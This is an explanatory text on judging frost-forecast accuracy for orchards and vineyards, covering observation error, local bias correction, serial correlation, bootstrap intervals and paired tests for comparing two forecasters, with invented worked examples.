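A logger that records once an hour will usually miss the lowest point of the night. In *Utilization of Real-Time Vineyard Observations to Produce Downscaled Temperature Forecasts*, Reynolds, Coleman and colleagues (2016) found that the true minima at 12 stations in northern California were up to 0.5 °C colder than the lowest hourly readings. This error always makes the observed minimum too warm, so it hides up to half a degree of a forecast's warm error. Sensor faults are also common. On any given day, 15 to 25 of the roughly 120 stations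 available to Reynolds and colleagues had at least one sensor sending erroneous data.

Growers can catch some of these problems by putting the thermometer in a bucket of ice water, where it should read 0 °C. Oswald and colleagues recount that in March 1974 the Wenatchee weather office checked more than 300 orchard thermometers this way and marked corrections on them.

Even a perfect air thermometer does not measure the crop's temperature. Leaves lose heat to the sky, and on clear, calm nights the air replaces it slowly. Kim, Yi and Seo (2026) note in *A plug-in energy-balance freezing module* that a leaf can then be several degrees colder than the air. Using data from 19 Korean stations with leaf sensors, they counted an hour as freezing when the leaf was wet and at or below 0 °C, whatever the air temperature. A forecast of +1 °C could be exactly right for the air on a night when leaves freeze.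 The gap between leaf and air temperature is widest in dry, still air, so a grower cannot correct for it with one fixed offset.

### The error of a perfect forecast

Mismatched times limit how accurate a forecast can appear. UK stations usually report the temperature ten minutes before the hour, while the forecasts are for the hour itself. Mittermaier and Stephenson (2015), in *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty*, measured the effect with one-minute readings from Heathrow Airport in June 2013. They treated the real temperature some minutes after each observation as a perfect forecast and compared it with that observation. The MAE was 0.22 °C for a gap of ten minutes and 0.44 °C for thirty. Much of this error came from the daily rise and fall in temperature, which can be corrected for, but 0.13 °C came from irregular fluctuations and could not be removed.

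For comparison, the Met Office's corrected forecasts for Heathrow in 2014 had an MAE of 0.6–0.8 °C at lead times of 6 to 33 hours, and the raw forecasts had 0.8–1.0 °C. If the timing error of 0.22 °C were independent of the forecast's other errors and similarly distributed, they would partly cancel, and removing it would lower an MAE of 0.70 °C only to about 0.66 °C. The timing error matters more for the best forecasts. About 15% of the six-hour forecasts differed from the observation by no more than 0.1 °C, the typical error of the instrument.

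These figures do not apply directly to a frost record, because a night's minimum is not tied to a particular minute. For a grower with a minimum thermometer and forecasts that are typically 1.5 °C off, the thermometer's position matters much more than its timing.

### Correcting forecasts to individual vineyards

The Russian River study shows how much local readings can improve a frost forecast. Vineyards north of San Francisco spray water on their vines during frosts, which can lower streams enough to strand young salmon. To predict more precisely where and when frost would come, Reynolds and colleagues built an automated system that used hourly data from 72 vineyards and a grid of cells about 0.3 km by 0.7 km. They estimated that the grid could resolve areas no smaller than about 1.1 km², which is larger than most of the vineyards.

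The system first adjusted each coarse forecast to the terrain, using the model's own change of temperature with height where possible. At every grid point, it then fitted a straight line relating the last 30 days of forecasts to the observations, and used that line to correct the new forecast.

Reynolds and colleagues tested the result at 40 vineyards from 20 February to 15 May 2015. Freezing nights were rare, so they scored forecasts of minima at or below 2 °C, which made up 15% of the observations. They used the equitable threat score, which is the share of hits among all cases with a forecast or observed minimum that low, after subtracting the hits expected by chance. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The correction raised the score by a factor of three to four for most sources of forecasts. With 15 hours' lead time, the National Weather Service forecast's score rose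 to nearly 0.5, more than four times its uncorrected score. The correction improved that forecast's MAE over all nights only slightly, but a modest shift in temperature can move many forecasts across a threshold.

The improvement was smaller at 12 sites where a commercial forecaster, Western Weather Group, also issued predictions. At these sites, correction raised the National Weather Service forecast's score only from 0.12 to 0.20 at 15 hours. The best corrected model scored 0.30 and Western Weather Group scored 0.36, although the company's staff could see the system's forecasts before issuing their own. Only 7 of the 12 sites sent live data to the system, and Reynolds and colleagues suggest that this lowered the system's scores. Even after correction, ECMWF's forecast never scored above 0.03 at these sites.

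Reynolds and colleagues call the results preliminary because they cover a single season. The correction made some forecasts worse when a new air mass arrived, because the previous 30 days were then a poor guide. They also tried averaging the errors from the five most similar days of the last 20, but this did no better than the regression.

### How far back a correction should look

The online scorecard described in *How Metrics Are Computed* uses a much simpler correction. For each model and station, it averages the forecast error over 180 days and all lead times, then subtracts that average from every forecast before scoring. This is meant to compare models more fairly by removing the fixed mismatch between a grid cell and a station, whereas the Russian River correction was designed to improve tomorrow's forecast.

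That single number is a poor guide to frost. If a model is 1 °C too cold in the afternoon and 1 °C too warm at dawn, the errors cancel and the correction is zero. A 180-day average also can't separate the terrain mismatch from a model's real bias, so the correction benefits a model that is consistently wrong for other reasons, although according to the scorecard's method page it cannot systematically help or hurt any type of model. The corrected score is relevant to a grower who will apply a similar correction, and the uncorrected score to one who will use the forecast as issued.

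A shorter window follows the seasons better but relies on fewer nights. Suppose the errors on individual nights are independent and scatter by 2 °C (their standard deviation) around a bias that drifts by 0.01 °C a day, or 0.9 °C over a 90-day spring. The correction is then wrong partly by chance and partly because it reflects an older bias:

| Nights in the window | Typical chance error | Error from drift | Combined |
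|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 °C | 0.06 °C | 0.63 °C |
| 30 | 0.37 °C | 0.16 °C | 0.40 °C |
| 60 | 0.26 °C | 0.31 °C | 0.40 °C |
| 180 | 0.15 °C | 0.91 °C | 0.92 °C |

The best window in this example is about 43 nights. It would be longer if the random errors were larger, and shorter if the drift were faster. Real forecasts show a similar pattern. In *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018), the chosen windows were 40 days for forecasts one day ahead, 100 days for five days ahead and 200 days for ten.

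Data from the same season in earlier years can ease the trade-off. In *Remember the past*, Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020) tested this at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. One method used only the latest 40 days, and another added the 81 days centred on the same date in each of up to four previous years. The longer record improved the CRPS by about 3–5%, but it gave no advantage at Alpine stations just after ECMWF had changed its model's resolution and, with it, the height of the model's terrain.

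A grower can therefore use last spring's errors to correct this spring's forecasts, but it helps to check first whether the model has changed. ECMWF introduced a new version of its physical model in May 2026, so a correction fitted in spring 2026 may not suit the new version's forecasts in spring 2027.

### Which observations count as the truth

Developers often verify models against an analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather made by combining observations with a model. This avoids some of the mismatch between cells and stations, but it can make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. For India in 2022, *MAUSAM* (2025) found that the errors of AI models were 15–45% larger against 458 weather stations than against ERA5, an analysis of past weather used to train most of those models.

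The choice of reference data can change which model scores better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on record-breaking heat in 2022. Both AI ensembles had clearly better Brier scores against ECMWF's operational analysis. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble scored better on records at midnight UTC three days ahead, but the AI ensembles still scored better at noon.

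Many records appeared in only one of the two analyses. ERA5 contained 622,799 cases and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Most of the AI ensembles' disadvantage when scored against ERA5 came from records that existed only in the operational analysis. The AI ensembles gave these records a high probability, which counted as a success against the operational analysis but a false alarm against ERA5. An older AI model trained on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in 2020, ranking first when scored against ERA5 and last when scored against the operational analysis.

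Wessel and colleagues also checked the 2022 forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The AI ensembles again did better than the physical ensemble, with Brier scores for record temperatures that were 7–10% better at a lead time of three days and 16–19% better at three and a half days. The stations are not a fully independent check, because both analyses use their data, but none of the models was trained on them directly. The study covers heat, so it does not show which model is best for frost.

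The same reversal can happen between two thermometers. Suppose one forecaster is unbiased at the airport and another is 1.5 °C too cold there, and their errors have equal scatter. The first is more accurate at the airport, but in an orchard that is always 1.5 °C colder, the second is unbiased and more accurate.

### From an airport score to an orchard

A forecast's error in the orchard is its error at the airport plus the amount by which the airport is warmer than the orchard. Suppose a forecaster is unbiased at the airport, with an RMSE of 1.4 °C in all kinds of weather. On the half of nights that are clear and calm, the orchard is 3 °C colder than the airport. On the other nights the two temperatures are equal.

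| Forecast used in the orchard | Bias, clear calm nights | Bias, other nights | Overall RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport forecast unchanged | +3.0 °C | 0.0 °C | 2.5 °C |
| 1.5 °C subtracted every night | +1.5 °C | −1.5 °C | 2.1 °C |
| 3 °C subtracted on clear, calm nights only | 0.0 °C | 0.0 °C | 1.4 °C |

The constant offset removes the overall bias but leaves the forecast 1.5 °C too warm on the nights that matter most. An offset for clear, calm nights works much better, provided the grower can tell in the evening that the night will stay clear and calm. The Weather Bureau seems to have recognized this need, since its 1930 survey map of Washington's Okanogan district gave average minimum temperatures only for nights with a large inversion.

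A good airport score is still useful evidence that the forecaster can predict the air mass, cloud and wind that the airport and the orchard usually share. It doesn't measure the difference between the two sites, but a grower can do that without any forecasts by comparing an orchard thermometer with the airport's readings on clear, calm nights. Until then, even a forecaster with an excellent airport score could be 3 °C too warm for the orchard in every radiation frost.

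## How far a short record can mislead about one forecaster

The forecaster in the invented ten-night record had an MAE of 1.1 °C. Ten other nights from the same spring would have given a different figure, even with the same forecaster, thermometer and orchard. A grower can estimate how different, as long as the nights in the record resemble the nights still to come.

### Standard errors for independent nights

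The standard error of a score is the typical size of its sampling error. The simplest case is an unbiased forecaster whose errors are independent from night to night and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a record of n nights:

- The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the errors has a variance of nσ² and their average has a variance of σ²/n. The standard error of the bias is therefore σ/√n.
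- The absolute errors average σ√(2/π), or 0.798σ. Their mean square is σ², which leaves a standard deviation of 0.603σ. The standard error of the MAE is 0.603σ/√n, or about 0.76/√n of the MAE itself.
- The squared errors average σ² and have a variance of 2σ⁴, so the standard error of the MSE is √(2/n) of its value. Taking a square root halves a small percentage error, so the standard error of the RMSE is about 1/√(2n) of its value.

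The table gives the standard errors for a forecaster with σ = 1.5 °C.

| Nights | Bias (long run 0 °C) | MAE (long run 1.20 °C) | RMSE (long run 1.50 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 °C | 0.29 °C (24%) | 0.34 °C (22%) |
| 30 | 0.27 °C | 0.17 °C (14%) | 0.19 °C (13%) |
| 90 | 0.16 °C | 0.10 °C (8%) | 0.11 °C (7%) |
| 365 | 0.08 °C | 0.05 °C (4%) | 0.06 °C (4%) |

About 95% of records give a score within two standard errors of the long-run value. Over ten nights, this forecaster's MAE could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 °C. Halving that range takes four times as many nights.

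Real errors often include a few very large ones, which make these figures too optimistic. If a forecaster's errors usually have a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, but one night in twenty is 6 °C too high or too low, the long-run RMSE is 1.8 °C. However, 60% of ten-night records contain no such night, and their RMSE will be around 1.2 °C. With the large errors included, the standard error of a ten-night RMSE is about 39% of its value instead of 22%. The figure for the MAE is 34%, so the MAE becomes the steadier score.

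### Which forecasters fit the ten nights

The ten errors in the invented record have a mean of +0.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.20 °C (dividing by n − 1, as is usual when estimating from a sample). The standard error of the bias is 1.20/√10 = 0.38 °C. Because the standard deviation is itself an estimate from ten nights, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The intervals are:

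| Measure | Value in the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | +0.5 °C | −0.36 to +1.36 °C |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 1.20 °C | 0.83 to 2.19 °C |
| MAE | 1.1 °C | 0.66 to 1.54 °C |
| Correlation | 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.98 |

Two very different forecasters are consistent with these intervals. One has no bias and errors with a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, which gives a long-run MAE of 0.8 °C. The other is 1.0 °C too warm on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.8 °C, which gives a long-run MAE of about 1.65 °C. The first forecaster is only 1.7 times as likely as the second to produce the ten errors in the record.

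The difference would matter a great deal in an orchard. The minimum falls more than 2 °C below the forecast on about 2% of nights with the good forecaster and on 29% with the poor one.

We also can't tell much about a forecaster from ten forecasts that were all within 2 °C. A forecaster who is that accurate on 86% of nights, the Met Office's one-day figure for spring 2026, has a 22% chance of getting all ten within 2 °C.

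### When one night's error resembles the last

Forecast errors are often related from one night to the next, because the same air mass may stay over the orchard for several nights, and a model that gets its temperature wrong once is likely to make a similar error again. These intervals assume that the errors are independent. The usual measure of this serial correlation is r, the correlation between errors on successive nights.

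With correlated errors, the variance of the average over n nights is

(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r_k]

where r_k is the correlation between errors k nights apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. If the correlation fades by the same factor each night, so that r_k = rᵏ, the bracket approaches (1 + r)/(1 − r) in a long record. The correlated nights then carry as much information about the bias as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. This is the effective sample size.

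| r | 10 nights count as | 30 nights count as | 90 nights count as | Standard error grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 73.6 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 48.5 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 100% |

With r = 0.3, the standard error of the bias in the invented record rises from 0.38 to 0.52 °C, and the 95% interval widens to about −0.7 to +1.7 °C. The shortcut formula slightly overstates the standard error for so few nights, since it gives 5.4 effective nights and the full sum gives 5.8. But correlated errors scatter less around their own average, so a short record tends to understate σ.

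Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, show the effect in forecasts of the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations. They averaged the forecast scores in runs of 16, and these averages had a variance of 0.15. After they shuffled the scores into random order, which destroys the serial correlation, the variance was 0.05. Successive scores had a correlation of 0.45, for which the formula gives a variance ratio of 2.6, close to the threefold difference they found.

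Jarman and Smith also show that correlation in the thing being forecast is a poor guide to correlation in the scores. In one of their systems, successive values were correlated but successive scores were not, and in another the reverse was true. Cold nights often come in runs, but this reduces the effective sample size only if the forecaster's errors do too.

A grower can't measure r from ten nights, because ten independent nights can easily produce any value between about −0.6 and +0.6 by chance. In the invented record r comes out at −0.5, and the formula would then count the ten nights as thirty. Using a value from a long record is safer.

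### Correlations measured at weather stations

*Probabilistic temperature forecasting based on an ensemble AR modification* (Möller and Gross, 2015) tested 24-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF at 383 stations in Germany over 453 days. The forecasts were for 1 or 2 a.m. local time, fairly close to the hours when frost forms. Errors on successive days were significantly correlated at every station. The largest p-value was 0.046, which in a series of that length implies that the weakest correlation was about 0.09.

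Much of this correlation probably comes from biases that drift slowly with the season. A correction that used each station's recent errors, including their serial correlation, had a mean absolute error of 2.036 °C. A standard correction that ignored serial correlation but was refitted on the latest 25 days did almost as well, at 2.042 °C.

Jobst, Möller and Groß (2024), in *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing*, used five years of data from 283 German stations and found that errors were still correlated over time after the seasonal part was removed. At Metzingen, their example station, the correlations were at most about 0.3. Across all the stations, accounting for serial correlation improved the CRPS by 4% at a lead time of one day and by 1% at five days. If the one-day gain came entirely from the correlation between successive errors,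 that correlation, r, would be about 0.28.

Neither German study scored nightly minima, and Jobst and colleagues' forecasts were for around midday. A value of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for overnight forecasts that have already had a local correction. Uncorrected forecasts may need a higher value.

Errors in forecasts made several days ahead can be much more persistent. Jang and Matteson (2021), in *Spatial Correlation in Weather Forecast Accuracy*, studied US National Weather Service forecasts of the daily high in 111 cities. In forecasts made six days ahead, the four main regional patterns of error had correlations of 0.53 to 0.65 from one day to the next. These correlations are for whole regions, and a single city also has local errors that may not persist. Still, a grower with ten consecutive daily forecasts, each made six days ahead, may have the equivalent of only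 three or four independent ones.

AI models have persistent errors too. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) corrects AI forecasts using a running memory of their recent errors. Averaged over several weather variables, the correction worked better when the memory had a half-life of seven days than when it had one of 1, 30 or 90 days. Correcting persistent bias improved forecasts of near-surface temperature most. If such a bias lasts a week or so, a ten-night record may contain only one or two episodes of it.

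A short record holds more information when its nights are further apart. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used 61 forecasts started six days apart. Even at a lead time of 35 days, the correlation between successive errors was only 0.08, so the 61 forecasts were equivalent to about 52 independent ones. Those forecasts were for pressure patterns high in the atmosphere, but ten frost nights spread over two months should also hold more information than ten in a row.

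### Hourly readings and the size of errors

Recording the temperature every hour for ten nights gives more than a hundred readings but adds little evidence. Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski (2019), in *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories*, measured how long errors persist within a single Met Office forecast for Heathrow Airport. Errors around midday were detectably correlated with errors from only the previous four or five hours, while for early-morning errors the correlation reached back 15 to 27 hours. An early-morning error therefore tends to have built up over the whole night, so the hourly readings mostly record the same mistake.

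Suppose a grower has ten readings a night and any two errors on the same night have a correlation of 0.8. Each night's ten readings then carry as much information as 1.2 independent ones, so a hundred readings count as about twelve. Treating all hundred as independent would make the standard error of the bias seem to be 0.12 °C instead of about 0.35 °C. Errors at 9 p.m. are also a poor guide to how well the forecaster predicts the minimum.

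The MAE needs its own effective sample size because it ignores the sign of each error, and absolute errors can be less correlated from night to night than signed errors. For unbiased, normally distributed errors with r = 0.3, the correlation between successive absolute errors is only about 0.08, so ten nights count as about 8.5 independent nights for the MAE, against 5.4 for the bias. If the forecasts have a large bias, nearly all the errors have the same sign, and the absolute errors are almost as correlated as the signed errors.

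Large errors can also cluster because some spells of weather are harder to forecast than others. Jobst and colleagues removed the serial correlation from the errors, but at one day's lead time the squared errors were still significantly correlated at 81% of the stations. An easy week can therefore make a forecaster look accurate even if the signs of the errors were random. The remedy is to calculate r separately from a long series of absolute errors.

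### Resampling the record

The formulas above rely on a normal distribution. The bootstrap avoids this by using the record itself as a stand-in for all the nights that might have happened. Mason describes the usual procedure, which for ten nights runs as follows:

1. Keep each night's forecast and observation together as a pair.
2. Draw ten pairs at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some nights will appear more than once and others not at all.
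3. Compute the score for this new set of ten.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores.

For the bias of the invented record, the bootstrap gives an interval of about −0.2 to +1.2 °C. This is narrower than the formula's −0.36 to +1.36 °C because the bootstrap treats the scatter of the ten errors as the true scatter, ignoring the uncertainty in that estimate. It also cannot produce an error larger than those in the record. If a forecaster is badly wrong one night in twenty and the record contains no such night, none of the resamples will contain one either.

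Drawing nights one at a time also breaks up any serial correlation. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive nights instead. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) used it to put intervals on the scores of an AI model tested on 337 forecasts from 2018. They joined the end of the record to its beginning, so that every forecast had the same chance of selection, and drew 5,000 resamples. They set the block length to the larger of n^(1/3) and 3(1 + r)/(1 − r). With 337 forecasts and r = 0.3, each block would be seven forecasts long and each resample would contain about 48 blocks.

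With ten nights and r = 0.3, the same rule gives blocks of about six nights. Each resample then has one run of six nights and one run of four, and there are only 100 possible combinations. For the invented record, the standard error of the bias should be larger than the figure that ignores serial correlation, but it is 0.19 °C, about half that figure. The 95% interval is +0.1 to +0.9 °C, which would seem to prove that the forecasts are too warm. The standard error is so small because warm and cold errors mostly alternate in the record, so they largely cancel within each run.

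Jarman and Smith warn that resampling is always difficult with very small samples. For ten nights, the formula with a borrowed value of r is cruder than the block bootstrap but less likely to mislead. The bootstrap becomes useful when the record holds many more blocks, perhaps after several seasons.

### Ten nights of the same weather

All the methods so far depend on the record being a fair sample of the nights the grower cares about. If it is, the sampling error is random and shrinks as nights accumulate. A record from only one kind of weather is not a fair sample, and adding more nights of the same kind doesn't correct the resulting error.

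A forecaster may be unbiased on cloudy nights but 2 °C too warm on clear, calm ones, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in both. A grower who starts a record during ten cloudy nights will typically find a bias near zero, with a 95% interval of about ±0.7 °C. After thirty cloudy nights, the interval shrinks to about ±0.4 °C. The calculation is correct for cloudy nights, but a record of only cloudy nights can't reveal the +2 °C bias on the clear, calm nights when radiation frost forms, which is far outside both intervals.

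Haiden's results for winter nights in central Europe, where the bias depended on cloud cover, show that this can happen in practice. Growers can guard against it by noting the cloud and wind each night and counting how many nights were clear and calm. If only two were, growers can learn almost nothing about frost forecasts from the record. With the invented record's standard deviation of 1.2 °C, a 95% interval for the bias from two nights would be about ±11 °C.

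A short record may also cover only one season. NOAA's *GFS 2-m Temperature Root Mean Square Error and Bias (Last 90 days)* plots recent scores for the main US global model. A grower who looks at the page in early December sees only the autumn. Jang and Matteson found that errors in the daily high varied more in winter than in summer, so a score from one season may not hold in another.

Even a record of several complete seasons may be unrepresentative. *An Error Analysis of Daily MOS Temperature Forecasts* (Fan, Engle and colleagues, 2013) found that errors in the US weather service's statistically corrected forecasts were dominated by slow variations, including an annual cycle, a long-term trend and a pattern resembling El Niño. El Niño events come years apart, so two consecutive springs could both fall in the same phase. A report by the Norwegian Meteorological Institute (2004) found that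 a correction method performed poorly when the character of the errors changed from one year to the next.

The forecasting system may also change during the record. Jewson (2003), in *Do medium range ensemble forecasts give useful predictions of temporal correlations?*, used a year of ECMWF forecasts for Heathrow and cautioned that the system might not have stayed the same throughout. If it did change, part of the record comes from a version no longer in use.

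The same limit applies to tests of AI models, however many places they cover. Almeida and colleagues found that their method reduced the RMSE by 11.0% on average, with a 95% interval of 10.2 to 11.8%. They tested it only on forecasts from 2018, and they list the single year among the study's limitations. The narrow interval describes how much the result might vary with a different set of days from similar weather, but it doesn't cover the difference between 2018 and another year.

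### Why an interval is more useful than a p-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the forecaster had no skill, or no bias. Mason argues against relying on p-values because they can show that a forecaster has some skill but not how much, as with Finley's tornado forecasts.

The same problem arises with bias. In the invented record, the interval for the bias is −0.36 to +1.36 °C, so the forecasts could be more than a degree too warm. A grower who saw only the p-value of 0.22 from a test for zero bias might conclude that they are unbiased. A year of forecasts with a bias of +0.15 °C and the same standard deviation would give a p-value of 0.02, which is "statistically significant", but the interval would be +0.03 to +0.27 °C, and no grower needs to worry about a bias that small. Both calculations assume that errors are independent from night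 to night.

P-values also depend heavily on the size of the record. Mason calculated that Finley's p-value would have been about 10²⁴ times larger with a tenth as many forecasts, even if Finley had forecast every tornado. So a perfect forecaster with a short record can have a much less impressive p-value than a mediocre one with a long record.

Two probability forecasters can also get the same p-value when one has a better score. A common way to get a p-value is to shuffle the observations many times and count how often the shuffled set scores better than the real one. In Mason's example, an event does not occur the first time but occurs the second. One forecaster gives probabilities of 10% and 90%, and another gives 20% and 80%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04, but shuffling gives both the same p-value.

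Intervals are also easy to misread. Mason warns against saying there is a 95% chance that the long-run value lies in a particular interval, such as −0.36 to +1.36 °C, because the 95% describes the method and not any single result. Some growers will have had ten unusually similar nights and will get a narrow interval that misses the long-run value, and they cannot tell this from their own record.

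### Nights already used for tuning

An interval also doesn't reveal artificial skill. Mason notes that searching through many possible predictors can greatly inflate the apparent skill. The usual precaution is to leave out one case at a time, refit the method and forecast the missing case. This can still overstate a method's skill if its builder chose from a large pool of candidates, and the builder may then need to hold back as much as 60% of the data. A grower who tries a dozen corrections and keeps the best is doing the same kind of search.

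Even the simplest correction can look better than it is. Subtracting the average error of 0.5 °C from every forecast in the invented record lowers the RMSE from 1.24 to 1.14 °C on those ten nights. But the 0.5 °C is itself an estimate, and the correction adds its sampling error to every future forecast. If the nights are independent, the best estimate of the corrected forecasts' RMSE on new nights is about 1.26 °C, slightly worse than with no correction.

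A fairer test uses only what the grower would have known at the time. Mason describes a procedure that fits the method to the first few cases, forecasts the next one, and adds that case to the data for the following forecast. This procedure may slightly underrate the method, because the early corrections rest on less data than later ones. In the invented record, subtracting the average of all previous errors from each night's forecast, starting on night 2, raises the RMSE from 1.27 to 1.37 °C.

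## How many nights it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Many growers have two forecasts for the same night, perhaps one free and one paid, and want to know which to follow. After ten nights, the interval around either forecaster's MAE is still wide. The difference between their MAEs can be easier to estimate, because both forecasters faced the same weather.

### Why the nights must match

Suppose the forecaster in the invented record (A) has a rival (B) who forecast the same ten nights. The table gives their absolute errors in °C.

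| Night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B minus A | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

B's MAE is 1.45 °C, against 1.1 °C for A. Computed separately, the 95% intervals are 0.66 to 1.54 °C for A and 0.83 to 2.07 °C for B, and the overlap suggests that ten nights cannot separate them. But much of the scatter behind those intervals comes from nights such as 3 and 5, which were hard for both forecasters. In the paired differences, the shared difficulty cancels:

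variance of the differences = s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two sets of absolute errors, and r is the correlation between them, which is 0.85. The variance is 0.38 + 0.75 − 0.90 = 0.23. If A and B had forecast different nights, the last term would be zero and the variance would be 1.13, about five times as large. The grower would then need about fifty nights from each forecaster to compare them as precisely as with ten shared nights.

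Comparing forecasters on different nights can also be unfair, since cloudy nights are easier to forecast than clear, calm ones. The forecasts must also have the same lead time and be checked against the same thermometer. If one forecaster issued no forecast on some nights, the grower has to leave those nights out for both, but should note the weather on them. Otherwise, a forecaster could skip difficult nights without it counting against them.

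A test that ignores the pairing can miss a real difference. *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill* (Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues, 2017) compared two sets of summer temperature forecasts from one climate model over 17 years. One set started from each year's actual soil and snow conditions, and the other from average conditions. In western Africa, their correlations with the observations differed by 0.06, and their correlation with each other was 0.98. A common test that treats them as independent gave a p-value of 0.37, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in a test that allowed for their similarity. Siegert and colleagues caution that a significant difference between such similar forecasts may not matter in practice.

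### Four tests on the same ten nights

The paired t-test divides the average paired difference by its standard error. For A and B, the average is 0.35 °C and the standard error is 0.47/√10 = 0.15 °C, so the ratio is 2.33. This is significant at the 5% level, because the threshold for ten nights is 2.26. The 95% interval for the average difference is +0.01 to +0.69 °C. The calculation assumes that the differences are independent from night to night and that their average is roughly normally distributed.

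The economists Diebold and Mariano published a more general test in 1995. It works for any score and allows the differences to be correlated from night to night. In the standard error, it replaces the variance of the differences, g₀, with

g₀ + 2 × (g₁ + g₂ + …)

where g₁ is the covariance between differences one night apart, g₂ between differences two nights apart, and so on up to a chosen limit. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, describe what this approach requires. It makes no assumptions about the forecasts themselves, but the average score must be close to normally distributed in a long record, and the record must be long enough to estimate its variance. They add that such estimates tend to be too low in small samples with serial correlation.

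The sign test counts which forecaster was closer each night, ignoring the size of the difference and leaving out ties. If the two forecasters are equally good, each night is like a coin toss, and the number of wins follows the binomial distribution. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, recommend the test because it makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed and lets the user define a "win" in almost any way. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise that ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of the nights each forecaster won.

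| Test | What it uses | What it assumes | p-value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Size of each difference | Independent nights, roughly normal average | 0.04 |
| Diebold-Mariano (up to g₁) | Size, and correlation between nights | A record long enough to estimate the correlation | Below 0.0001 |
| Wilcoxon | Rank of each difference | Independent nights, symmetric differences | 0.09 |
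| Sign test | Who was closer | Independent nights | 0.11 |

The Diebold-Mariano result is the least trustworthy, although it looks by far the strongest. By chance, large and small differences tended to alternate in these ten nights, so the estimated g₁ is negative, which halves the standard error. The t-test's result is also fragile, because widening its interval by only 7%, a reasonable allowance for weak serial correlation, would make it −0.01 to +0.71 °C, which includes zero.

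A poor forecaster can also do well in a sign test. If a forecaster is 0.2 °C closer than a rival on nine nights and 5 °C too warm on the tenth, the sign test favours that forecaster at the 5% level, even though the tenth may have been the only night that killed blossom. The grower could instead count a win only when one forecast was on the right side of the critical temperature and the other was not. This is closer to the decision the grower has to make, but most nights would then be ties.

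### How many wins are enough

DelSole and Tippett tabulate the number of wins needed for significance at the 5% level, testing for a difference in either direction. Five nights are too few, because if two forecasters are equally good, there is a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, that one of them wins all five. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the better forecaster wins enough nights.

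| Independent nights | Wins needed | Chance if really closer on 60% of nights | Chance if really closer on 70% of nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% |
| 30 | 21 | 18% | 59% |
| 90 | 55 | 46% | 97% |

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. When a grower compares two forecasters over thirty nights and finds no significant difference, low power is often the reason. If one forecaster is closer on 60% of nights, a thirty-night test would miss the difference more than four times in five.

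Statisticians usually aim for a power of at least 80%. If the better forecaster is closer on a share p of nights, the sign test needs about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

independent nights. For p = 0.55, this is (1.398 / 0.05)², or about 780 nights, which is nearly nine springs of 90 nights each. For p = 0.6 it is about 190 nights, and for p = 0.7 about 47.

The t-test needs fewer nights because it uses the size of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 500 nights would be enough in the 55% case. The number of nights needed for 80% power is 7.85 × (s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and d is the true difference in MAE. The next table applies this formula to two forecasters whose errors have a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C, which gives each an MAE of about 1.2 °C.

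| Correlation between absolute errors | MAE differs by 0.1 °C | by 0.2 °C | by 0.3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as if on different nights) | 1,280 nights | 320 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 160 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 260 | 65 | 30 |

A difference that takes hundreds of nights to detect may be too small to matter. With a correlation of 0.8, a forecaster who is closer on 55% of nights has an MAE only about 0.07 °C lower, which would make no difference to an orchard. A grower who cannot separate two forecasters after a full spring can reasonably choose the cheaper one, or go by other evidence such as their records elsewhere. The exception is a forecaster who is usually as good as the rival but occasionally makes a very large error, because a short record can easily miss such errors even though they do enough damage to decide the choice.

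Seasonal forecasters have even less data, because each year has only one summer. Siegert and colleagues concluded from power calculations that tests of an improvement should use about 40 years of hindcasts.

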